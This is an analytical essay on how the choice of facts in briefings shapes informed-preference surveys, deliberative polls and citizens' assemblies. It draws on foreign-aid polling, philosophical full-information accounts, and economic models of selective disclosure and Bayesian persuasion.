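# Who Selects the Information in Informed-Preference Elicitation

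## What an informed preference is and how a briefing produces it

Governments, researchers and some AI companies want to know what people would think about a question if they knew more about it. They usually give a group of people information and then ask for their judgment. An *informed preference* is what a person wants or judges best after receiving relevant information, and a *raw preference* is what the same person says without it. The *briefing* is everything participants hear or read before answering, including documents, expert testimony and chatbot replies. Someone has to decide what goes into the briefing, and that decision can change the answers.

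In February 2025, KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, asked 1,322 adults whether the United States spends too much, too little or about the right amount on foreign aid, and 58% answered "too much" (KFF, 2025). KFF then told the same people that aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget, and asked again. The share answering "too much" fell to 34%, while the share answering "too little" rose by 17 points to 28%. "Too much" fell by 31 points among Republicans, 26 among independents and 14 among Democrats.

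One sentence could do this because most people greatly overestimated the spending. KFF's respondents guessed, on average, that aid takes 26% of the budget. In another survey from the same month, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025), the median guess was 20%, and the median respondent thought the share should be about 10%. Someone who gave both of those answers would say "too much" before the briefing, since 20% is twice what she wants. After learning that the true figure is 1%, she should say "too little" if she still wants 10%, even though her values have not changed.

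Only 28% of the actual respondents in KFF's sample ended up at "too little", which suggests that "10%" was a loose guess for many people rather than a firm target. IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, also reports that substantial disagreement remains after the correction, especially between political groups.

The *designer* of such an exercise is the person or body that decides how it runs, including who writes the briefing. The *briefer* writes or delivers the briefing, and may be a person, a committee or an AI model. KFF was both designer and briefer. The *fact pool* is all the true and relevant statements the briefer can draw from. KFF drew one statement from the pool on foreign aid, which is very large and includes facts about what other countries give, how many people a programme treats and how much money corrupt officials take.

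### Three formats

An *informed survey* is a questionnaire that gives each respondent facts and arguments before asking for a judgment. Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, dates the format to the 1990s. Respondents complete it online and alone, so they can't talk to anyone or ask questions. A research team can design and run one in a few months.

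The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland built its foreign aid survey this way. Respondents first guessed how much the country spends on aid. They then read the true share of the budget and a comparison with other developed countries, and rated four pairs of arguments for and against aid in general. The survey then covered six programmes, from humanitarian relief to democracy and human rights. For each one, respondents read what the government spends and what the money is for, rated further arguments, and then recommended a level of spending on a seven-point scale. Depending on the programme, between 56% and 67% wanted to maintain or increase spending.

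Each of the eight general arguments convinced a majority. Two thirds accepted that the United States has a moral responsibility to help poor countries, and nearly eight in ten accepted that problems at home matter more. If people find both sides convincing, their final answer may well depend on which arguments they read.

A *deliberative poll* adds discussion and a second measurement. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed it in 1988 to fix a problem with ordinary polling. According to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), he thought that people have an incentive to stay ignorant about many public issues because learning about them takes more time and effort than it is worth. Pollsters question them anyway and collect "phantom opinions", which people did not hold before they were asked. Fishkin wanted a poll that would model the opinions people would hold if they were given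 "a more adequate chance" to weigh the issues, a phrase from his 1991 book quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 British citizens spent two days considering policies against crime.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the procedure:

1. Interviewers survey a random sample of the public and invite its members to an event.
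2. The organisers send those who accept a briefing document. It sets out the main arguments for and against the proposals that politicians and experts are already debating.
3. At the event, usually a weekend, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators. The organisers assign people to groups at random.
4. The groups draw up questions and put them to panels of policy experts and policymakers, going back and forth between group discussion and these full sessions.
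5. Participants answer the survey again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

Part of the moderators' job in step 3 is to make sure that every major argument in the document comes up in every group. This gives the document more influence than ordinary reading matter would have, because an argument it omits comes up only if a participant or panellist happens to think of it. The designer does not control what participants hear in the weeks before the event, when they follow the news and talk to family and friends, mostly people who already agree with them.

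A *citizens' assembly* is a group, drawn by lottery, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. A *citizens' jury* is a smaller version. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD report, gives averages of 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings for an assembly, about 34 people and four days for a jury, and 226 people and 1.6 days for a deliberative poll.

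A public authority commissions an assembly, and a separate organisation usually runs it. According to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, a project team from both bodies leads the design and sets up a "content group" of academics, independent experts and other interested parties. The content group writes an information kit and lists the speakers. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes the next steps. Members read the kit, question the speakers and say what they think is missing, and the organisers bring in further speakers to fill the gaps. Members then weigh the options, draft recommendations over several rounds and vote on each one. DemocracyNext sets the threshold for adoption at 75–80% support, though Česnulaitytė found that a majority vote is most common.

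Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, assembly members can ask for more evidence. Česnulaitytė describes the poll as a rigid design that does not let participants influence the process. It is rigid because comparing answers before and after deliberation requires asking the same questions both times.

### Where somebody chooses the information

In all three formats the written briefing is only one of the places where somebody decides what participants will know.

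| What somebody chooses | Informed survey | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Research team, often starting from a proposal by legislators or officials | Organisers and sponsors | Commissioning authority and operator |
| The options | Research team, through the answer scale | Organisers, through the survey questions and the proposals in the document | Members, who draft their own recommendations within the question |
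| The facts | Research team | Authors of the briefing document | Content group, with additions at members' request |
| The arguments | Research team | Authors of the document, then panellists and participants | Content group, speakers and members |
| The experts | None appear before respondents | Organisers, often under an advisory board | Content group, with additions at members' request |
| The answers to participants' questions | Nobody, since respondents cannot ask | Panellists | Speakers, and organisers who prepare extra material |

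People first get information from the question itself, which is easy to overlook. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz asks organisers to phrase the question neutrally and in plain language, but this still leaves open what to ask about. In the KFF poll, 58% said that the country spent too much on "foreign aid", but only 43% said the same about efforts to improve health in developing countries, which are part of foreign aid. Respondents may like health programmes better than other aid. Even so, by choosing one of these subjects over the other, a designer has already told people what to picture.

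The options offered to respondents also affect the result. KFF asked people who had answered "too much" a follow-up question, and found that 43% of all respondents wanted to scale aid back and 13% wanted to end it. A poll that stopped at "too much" would have combined the two groups, and a politician could have quoted the total in support of either policy.

Even a plain number in a briefing needs a date, because the amount can change. In its February 2025 briefing, the Program for Public Consultation told respondents that aid came to about $72 billion. US disbursements then fell from $72 billion to $47 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*. A designer who reused the briefing a year later would be giving respondents an outdated figure.

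The answers to participants' questions are the hardest part to inspect in advance, because nobody knows what people will ask. Fishkin and Luskin point out that participants mostly ask the panels about consequences, costs and trade-offs, and that such questions rarely have one undisputed answer. Whoever picks the panellists therefore decides, within limits, which answers participants will hear.

### Selection, emphasis, ordering and framing

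Once a briefer has the fact pool, they still have to turn it into something people can read in the time they have. The foreign aid survey illustrates most of the choices this involves.

*Selection* is which facts the briefing includes. A briefer could state that the United States gives more aid in total than other countries, and leave out that it gives less than most of them relative to the size of its economy. The Program for Public Consultation included both facts. *Emphasis* is how much space each fact gets. A briefer could give a page to corrupt governments and a line to disease control. *Ordering* is which facts and arguments come first. The survey alternated its general arguments, opening with one for aid and closing with one against it. *Framing* is the words and units in which the briefer describes a fact. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, which reproduces the survey's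 briefing, describes the same spending as 1% of the budget and about $60 a year from the median taxpayer, which both sound small, and as $72 billion, which sounds enormous.

A briefer can make every one of these choices without writing a false sentence, so checking a briefing for accuracy will not reveal them.

### Why AI developers want informed preferences

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an early case for building AI on informed rather than raw preferences. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and faces two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that gives him box A follows his request but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should instead act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and met several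 further conditions.

The same reasoning applies to much more modest systems. A *value-elicitation pipeline* collects people's judgments and turns them into rules or training data for an AI system. If people answer questions about AI that they have barely considered, a developer who uses their raw answers builds their factual mistakes into the product. Several AI companies have therefore given members of the public information before asking for their views.

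Fred's choice is an easy case because only one fact matters, nobody disputes its relevance, and Fred would change his mind once he heard it. Yudkowsky then gives a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible versions of the educated Fred would probably write different AIs. He also warns that a procedure described as extrapolating what people want may not actually do so.

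Most questions that designers put to the public fall between the two. On foreign aid, correcting the 26% guess is close to telling Fred about box B. What else to tell people is a matter of judgment, and appealing to "full information", which philosophers have tried to define, does not settle it.

### Whose view the result reports

Designers present the results of these exercises as a finding about the public. The *Deliberative Polling Synopsis*, a short description of the method, states that the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if it had more opportunity to become informed and engaged. Participedia records an objection from the political scientist Robert Shapiro that a deliberative poll can only project what opinion would look like under tightly controlled conditions. The briefing is one of those conditions. Part of the result comes from the participants'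 values and part may come from the briefer, and the final percentages do not separate the two.

*Steering* means moving a result through the choice of information, whether or not anyone intends it. It is hard to detect from outside. After KFF's single sentence giving the 1% figure, 34% of respondents said that the country spent too much on aid. The Program for Public Consultation gave its respondents the same figure and much more, including arguments against aid, and as many as 44% of them then wanted to cut humanitarian relief. Because the two surveys asked different questions of different people, they cannot show whether the briefings caused the gap.

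Leaving people without a briefing would not remove the problem, because a raw preference also depends on what someone has heard, even if it has no identifiable briefer. The average respondent who put aid at a quarter of the budget got that impression from sources that no advisory board had checked. This is a fair argument for informing people before asking them, but not for trusting any particular briefing.

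Many deliberative polls survey a separate random sample that never attends the event, which lets the organisers check whether the event, rather than outside news, changed participants' opinions. But this comparison cannot show whether a different and equally accurate briefing would have changed their opinions differently, because all the participants received the same one. To find that out, a designer would have to measure *briefing sensitivity*, which is how much the recorded preferences change when the briefing changes and everything else stays fixed.

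## Why "full information" does not settle what to tell people

A designer might try to avoid choosing the facts by telling people everything. No real exercise could do this, but full information might still serve as a target. If there were one answer that a person would give after learning everything, a designer could grade a briefing by how close it brings people to that answer.

Philosophers have examined this target closely, mostly because they wanted to know what is good for a person. What someone wants is a poor guide to that, since people often want things because of mistaken beliefs. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. On a *full-information account*, what is good for her is roughly what she would want if she knew all the facts.

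### Two definitions of a fully informed person

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant information and sees which desires remain. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person has to picture every item of available information that would have a specific effect on his desires. The available information consists of the accepted science of his day, factual claims that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Brandt allows no appeals to prestige, evaluative language, rewards or artificially induced moods, because he wants the procedure to be free of values.

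Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, allows information beyond the science of the day. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Railton calls this improved person A+. Something is good for A, roughly, if A+ would want A to want it if he were about to step into A's place.

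Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want for A rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a version of him who knew everything would not need to. This example comes from a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous user crazy88.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of him who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Like the KFF respondents who thought that aid took a quarter of the budget, Lonnie lacks one fact that plainly bears on his goal. Harder decisions depend on many facts, which makes the fully informed person difficult to describe.

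### What the facts leave open

A smoker deciding whether to quit could read a table of death rates or watch a film of a man his own age struggling to breathe. Both show the same danger, but the film will probably affect him more. Velleman raises this kind of problem against Brandt, arguing that the same facts can take different forms in someone's mind, with different effects on what he wants. Even a person who knew every fact would therefore need a further rule about how to picture them. Requiring vividness doesn't supply that rule, because a fact has many vivid forms. Giving the smoker both the table and the film doesn't either, since somebody still has to decide how long he spends on each.

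Some knowledge may be impossible to convey in a table or a film. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls such accounts "unworkable", partly because he thinks that a person can judge some lives only by living them. An adviser who tried living them one after another would be changed by the first life before beginning the second. For example, someone who has spent thirty years as a celebrated musician can't find out what a quiet life is like for a person who has never been famous.

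Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before the next and gets all the memories back at the end. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, Sobel has two objections to this. Remembering a life from such a different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. The writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, treats the second worry as anthropomorphism, since a sufficiently powerful mind need not share human weaknesses. The same essay reports a more direct reply by Anton Tupa, who holds that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it.

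Designers of real exercises face the first half of Sobel's problem whenever a question concerns an experience that most participants have not had. A citizens' jury on disability benefits might include nobody who lives with constant pain. The designer can invite a speaker who does, and who would probably teach the jurors more than a page of statistics would, but she must choose that speaker from thousands of people whose experiences differ.

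Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that even an adviser who knew every life from the inside could choose between them. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) illustrates the point with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Fully appreciating either one takes a certain sort of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality, and so no standpoint from which to rank the two lives, even though she knew what each was like.

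Rosati also argues that the real person might have no reason to care about the adviser's ranking. To understand how someone's bluntness hurts her friends, the adviser has to empathize with them. If the real person doesn't, the advice may move her no more than a chocolate lover's choice of dessert would move someone who hates chocolate.

Norlin thinks Rosati has found serious difficulties but has not proved that an ideal adviser is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are already among her motives, so her informed judgment can take account of them. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which a person knows *all there is to know* about her options. Rosati might accept an account on which a person knows all she is capable of knowing.

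Settling for less than full information is sensible, and real exercises have to do it anyway, but somebody then has to choose which information to include. One obvious answer is Brandt's, which limits it to the science of the person's own day. Loeb (1995) objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date, so that what is good for a patient could change whenever a journal published a new result. This is less of a problem for designers than for philosophers, because an assembly can date its recommendations and a later assembly can revise them.

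According to gwern, Loeb also worries that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that people's judgments of what is good would change as they learned more. The second worry applies to designers too. Participants in a deliberative poll stop learning after a weekend, and another day of evidence might have changed their answers again.

Railton anticipated some of these problems, mostly in his footnotes. He accepts that informing people may disturb the interests an investigator is trying to observe, and notes that surveys have the same effect on ordinary preferences. He also asks whether full information would determine a person's desires at all. But he argues that small changes in belief have fairly predictable effects. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might turn him into Lonnie-Plus.

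Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if". His second argument is that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, but he adds that A+'s beliefs may be definite only "given a choice of language". These two reservations correspond to two choices a briefer makes, how to order the facts and how to frame them. Ten facts can be presented in 3,628,800 orders. If the order matters, "the person A would be with full information" describes many people who may want different things. Whether order matters is partly an empirical question, which experimenters can test on real briefings.

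Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that A+ cannot reasonably want A to want something unless A has some rational way of coming to want it. What A+ can recommend therefore depends on what information A+ could reliably convey to A, so even with perfect knowledge, Lonnie-Plus would also have to write a briefing.

### The argument from finite attention

Most of these objections concern imaginary people with unlimited minds. A simpler argument applies to anyone who has to write a briefing for real ones:

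1. People can attend to only a limited amount, so every briefing leaves out part of the fact pool.
2. A briefer who leaves facts out needs a standard of relevance for deciding which ones to keep.
3. Which facts are relevant depends partly on what one values.
4. The briefer has to apply the standard before the exercise has measured what the participants value.
5. Therefore values that the exercise has not measured, usually the briefer's own, help to shape the result.

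The first premise is hard to deny. An average citizens' assembly lasts 18.8 days, or about 113 hours at six hours a day, and members spend much of that time talking to each other. Brandt accepted the same limit for individuals. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, quotes him as admitting that people fall short of ideal rationality because of the "finite capacity of our minds", which cannot hold every feature of the alternatives equally in view. Letting participants ask questions helps, because they then choose some of the facts themselves, but they are unlikely to ask about something they have never heard of. Even if their attention were unlimited, Velleman's problem would remain, because somebody would still choose how to present each fact.

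A briefer might try to get around the second premise by drawing facts at random. Suppose a town asks a jury of residents whether to close its main street to cars. The fact pool lists the lost parking spaces block by block, in nine entries, and the improvement in air quality in one. A random draw would produce a parking fact nine times out of ten. If the briefer merged the nine entries into one total, parking and air quality would be equally likely to be drawn. She must therefore decide what counts as one fact before she draws, and that decision affects what the jury is likely to hear, as a standard of relevance would have. She also has to exclude the endless true statements that have nothing to do with the street.

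The third premise contains the word "partly" because relevance is partly a factual matter. A traffic engineer can say which facts help to predict how many cars will use the neighbouring roads, regardless of anyone's opinion of cars. But she cannot tell from her training whether the briefing should give the most space to neighbouring roads, shop takings or asthma, because that depends on how much each outcome matters.

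Brandt tried to define relevance without any such judgment. On his definition, information is relevant to a desire if it would affect that desire. Piper objects that this gives strange results. Suppose a man wants to drink himself into oblivion, and reading about liver damage in a medical journal does not change that desire. By Brandt's definition, the damage to his liver is then irrelevant to whether his desire is rational.

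Brandt's definition would be no more useful to the town's briefer. To apply it, she would first have to test which facts changed people's minds. If the air-quality figures changed nobody's mind, she could leave them out, even if the jurors would have been angry to learn that she had withheld them. The definition would also count a description of one gruesome accident as relevant if it changed everyone's mind, however unusual the accident was.

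The fourth premise is true of most current exercises, because the briefing comes before the final questionnaire or vote. A deliberative poll also surveys people before the event, but by then the organisers have normally settled the topic, and the answers are the raw preferences that the briefing is supposed to improve.

The conclusion does not imply that the briefer is biased. Her values might shift a percentage by a fraction of a point or turn a majority into a minority, and only measurement can show which.

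A designer could still try to avoid the conclusion by defining an informed preference as whatever people report after the official briefing, but she would then lose the usual reason for making the briefing better. This follows an argument by the philosopher David Enoch, which gwern quotes. People charge the battery in a watch because they want the watch to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were by definition whatever the watch showed, they would not have that reason to charge it.

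### How much of the problem the replies remove

The most promising reply is that the briefer can use the participants' values instead of her own. Before writing anything, she could ask the jurors what they care about. If they name noise, trade and safety, she finds the facts that bear on those. This need not be circular, because a juror can know that she cares about safety before she has a view on closing the street. Citizens' assemblies already do part of this when they let members request evidence.

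Choosing information by what people already care about works less well when they have not yet encountered something they would care about. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. The festival is worth mentioning only if he would enjoy it, and his present wants may not show whether he would, because some people become devoted to music only after hearing it. Zhuang argues that an observer cannot work out what a fully informed David would want without already knowing what is good for him. A briefer who asks jurors to list their concerns has a milder version of this problem, since the list will leave out any concern that none of them has come across.

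Selecting information by its relevance to people's own values is harder still in a group. If one juror cares about trade and another about asthma, they need different briefings. The designer can give each juror a separate one, but then she cannot tell how much of their disagreement comes from their values and how much from what she told them. If she gives them all the same briefing, she has to decide how to divide it between trade and asthma.

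A second reply is that people with very different values would still agree about most of what a briefing should contain. This is often true, and it is reason enough to reject the worst briefings. Suppose that closing the main street would send all its traffic over an old bridge, which engineers have found too weak to carry lorries. One briefing contains the false claim that the bridge is sound, and another contains nothing false but leaves the bridge out. A shopkeeper who needs deliveries, a parent who wants a quieter street and a cyclist who wants the cars gone can all object to both briefings, because a collapse would be a disaster for each of them. None of them has to be neutral or know everything to see, from her own aims, that she needed to know about the weak bridge. Lonnie could complain in the same way about a doctor who recommended milk, or who talked only about how good it tastes.

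The designer can turn this into a practical test by asking people who disagree about the policy whether they would object to leaving out a given fact. If all of them would, the fact belongs in the briefing. If only one side would, the test doesn't settle whether to include it, and such facts are often the ones that would change votes.

Defenders of full information can also say that a target is useful even if nobody can reach it. Railton treats a person's actual wants as better or worse approximations of what is best for him. The LessWrong post similarly distinguishes a theory that defines what is good for someone, which has to give a plausible answer in every case, from a method for finding out, which only has to be reasonably accurate. According to gwern, Stephen Campbell answers Sobel by arguing that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people manage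 to compare flavours of ice cream. Murphy (1999) adds that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms altogether.

This reply justifies some comparisons. A briefing that mentions the weak bridge is better than the same briefing without it, and we can see why without a complete description of the fully informed juror. But the reply leaves many pairs of briefings unranked. When each briefing includes something the other lacks, the ideal of full information does not determine which is closer to it, because a fully informed juror would have read both.

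Adding true facts does not always bring people closer to the target either. Suppose shop takings in a similar town fell in the first year after a closure and recovered in the second. Jurors who hear only about the first year know more than jurors who hear nothing, but they are probably further from the view they would hold with full information.

Once the briefer has included the bridge and both years of takings, she may have one page left. She could fill it with evidence about deliveries to shops or about asthma among children on the street. The shopkeeper and the parent would choose different evidence, and neither would be mistaken. In a closely divided jury, that choice could decide the vote.

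## How a selection of true facts can steer a result

Invented numbers for the town's vote on closing its main street show how much the choice of facts can matter. Suppose exactly six facts bear on the decision. Each has a *weight*, which is how far it moves a resident towards supporting the closure (positive) or opposing it (negative). Cleaner air has a weight of +3, fewer accidents +2 and room for café tables +1. Lost trade for the shops has a weight of −3, extra traffic in neighbouring streets −2 and fewer parking spaces −1. The weights add up to zero, so learning all six facts would leave a resident's view unchanged.

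The briefing has room for four facts, and the town requires two from each side. One briefer writes Briefing A, which covers air, accidents, neighbouring traffic and parking. Another writes Briefing B, which covers accidents, café tables, lost trade and neighbouring traffic. The weights of the facts add up to +2 in Briefing A and −2 in Briefing B.

Residents' initial leanings are spread evenly from −5 to +5. A resident supports the closure if her leaning plus the briefing's total is above zero. With all six facts, the half of the town that leans above 0 supports it. Briefing A also persuades residents between −2 and 0, while Briefing B loses the support of those between 0 and +2.

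| What residents read | Total weight | Support |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 0 | 50% |
| Briefing A: +3, +2, −2, −1 | +2 | 70% |
| Briefing B: +2, +1, −3, −2 | −2 | 30% |
| The most favourable four facts: +3, +2, +1, −1 | +5 | 100% |
| The least favourable four facts: +1, −1, −2, −3 | −5 | 0% |

A and B contain only true statements and give each side two facts, yet they produce opposite majorities. The town's rule still helps by limiting a briefer to results between 30% and 70%, whereas any result from 0% to 100% would be possible without it. Of the nine briefings the rule allows, three leave support at 50%, four move it by 10 points, and only A and B move it by 20.

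These numbers depend on how many people start near the middle. If leanings ran only from −2.5 to +2.5, Briefing A would produce 90% support and Briefing B 10%. If half the town started below −3 and the other half above +3, neither briefing would change any votes.

### Balance by count and balance by weight

The town's rule requires *balance by count*, the same number of facts on each side. *Balance by weight* means that the facts on each side have the same total weight. A briefing that set cleaner air (+3) against neighbouring traffic and parking (−2 and −1) would be balanced by weight but not by count, and supporters of the closure would probably complain that they got one fact and their opponents two.

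Anyone can check whether a briefing has the same number of facts on each side, but to check balance by weight, the briefer has to know how much each fact matters to the readers, and readers differ. Suppose half the residents care a lot about café tables (+3) and little about air (+1), and give the other four facts the same weights as everyone else. The full set still adds up to zero for them. The briefer leaves out café tables and parking, which she considers the two least important facts. For the residents with the original weights, the remaining four add up to zero, and 50% of them support the closure. For the other half they add up to −2, and only 30% support it. Overall support is 40%, but it would have been 50% in both groups if everyone had read all six facts.

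One briefing, which left out accidents and neighbouring traffic, would have worked for both groups. But the briefer could have found it only if she already knew both groups' weights.

Balance by weight is also the wrong goal when the facts favour one side. Suppose the shops would not lose any trade, so the fact about lost trade drops out of the pool. The other five facts add up to +3, and 80% of residents would support the closure after reading them all. A briefer who wanted balance by weight could choose only the facts about accidents, café tables, traffic and parking, which add up to zero. Support would then be 50%, and the two sides would look equal even though the case for closure is strong.

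### When readers can work out what is missing

So far the residents have given no thought to what the briefer left out. More suspicious residents might do better. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, suspicion forces a briefer to reveal everything, a result known as *unravelling*.

Suppose a ministry tests a job-training programme and gets a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. It wants readers to think as well of the programme as possible. It can publish the score or withhold it, but it can't lie.

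1. If the ministry kept quiet whatever the score, readers would assume the average, which is 3. A ministry with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better to publish.
2. Readers can work this out, so they take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. A ministry with a 3 now publishes too.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a ministry with a 2 publishes.
4. Only a ministry with a 1 keeps quiet, and readers correctly conclude that the score was 1.

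The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published this argument in 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

A second version of Milgrom's model is closer to a briefing, because the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as many as she can absorb, and she assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one she heard. She therefore allows for his selection, but she never learns the missing facts.

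A resident who read Briefing A could reason in a similar way if she knew that its author favoured the closure and that each side had three facts. He would have chosen the two heaviest facts in favour and the two lightest against. The missing fact in favour therefore weighs at most 2 and the missing fact against weighs at least 2, so she should treat the briefing's total of +2 as too high.

### Why suspicion often fails

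Unravelling requires the buyer to know when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of facts uncertain, but does not pursue the idea. Ronald Dye studied a similar problem in 1985. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Dye found that unravelling is incomplete when readers cannot tell whether a silent sender is hiding something or doesn't know.

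Suppose five of ten ministries never tested their programmes, and the other five scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ministries that scored 1 and 2 stay silent, as do the five with no score to report. The best guess about a silent ministry's programme is then about 2.6, because most silent ministries have untested programmes, which average 3. That guess is higher than either hidden score, so the two low-scoring ministries have no reason to publish.

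Readers of a public briefing usually can't tell whether the briefer has omitted evidence. If a pamphlet doesn't mention asthma, for example, a resident doesn't know whether the briefer left out a study or nobody ever did one. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender whose readers cannot verify how much data he saw or whether he omitted any. His best strategy is roughly to claim that things are somewhat better than they are, and then to present evidence that looks the way honest evidence would if the claim were true. Honest evidence usually includes some bad news, so a few unfavourable facts in a briefing are only weak evidence that nobody selected the rest.

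Readers also have to know what the briefer wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision-maker may be able to rely on a single interested party, but only if she is sophisticated and knows both which matters are relevant and what that party prefers. In a poll or an assembly, the briefer usually presents herself as neutral. A resident who suspects that her briefing leans one way, but doesn't know which, cannot correct for it, and the briefer may not know which way it leans either.

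The form of the question also affects what a sender discloses. Milgrom's buyer can buy slightly more whenever the product looks slightly better, so the salesman has a reason to disclose every piece of good news. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that a sender can withhold information when readers have only a limited number of possible responses. Suppose readers vote for the training programme whenever they expect a score of at least 2.5. If every ministry keeps quiet, readers expect a 3 and vote yes. Even a ministry with a 5 gains nothing by publishing, so readers learn nothing about the score from silence. Many surveys and most assemblies end with a vote of this kind.

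All of this assumes that people reason as well as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

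Participants in a deliberative poll or an assembly get hardly any feedback of this kind, because they usually read one briefing and nobody later shows them what it left out. They also have a harder task than the receivers in the game, since most briefings disclose a great deal and omit only particular points. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment on this kind of partial disclosure. Senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes rather than one, because they expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

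*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, a task that more closely resembles writing a briefing. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions. This suggests that ordinary people can learn to select evidence strategically, while the other two experiments suggest that they are worse at noticing when someone does it to them.

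### Steering a reader who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selected information can steer even people who reason well, so teaching participants to be more suspicious would not always be enough. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

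A prosecutor brings 100 defendants before a judge, and 30 of them are guilty. If he investigates nothing, each defendant is probably innocent and the judge acquits them all. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts 30. He can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then sees evidence of guilt against 60 people and knows that half of them are guilty. In the model, she convicts when the chances are exactly even, so she convicts all 60.

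She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70. Yet the prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from 0% to 60%.

This works because correct reasoning limits only the average of the judge's beliefs. Before the investigation she puts the chance of guilt at 30%. Afterwards she puts it at 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, which still averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, some investigation would produce it. The prosecutor can therefore choose whichever set gets him the most convictions.

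The highest conviction rate he can achieve is *p*/*t*, where *p* is the judge's initial belief that the defendant is guilty and *t*, which is greater than *p*, is the lowest belief at which she convicts. In the example this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A demanding standard of proof protects her better than suspicion does. If she insisted on being 90% sure, the highest rate would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, barely more than the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

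A designer could use the same method on the public. Suppose a city wants citizens' juries to approve waste incinerators. Jurors initially think any given incinerator has a 30% chance of being safe, and they will approve one if they come to think the chance is at least 50%. The city orders an inspection that every safe incinerator passes and that three sevenths of the unsafe ones also pass. It publishes each result and describes the inspection accurately, and the juries approve 60% of the incinerators. The city steered the juries by choosing which inspection to order, before anyone wrote a briefing.

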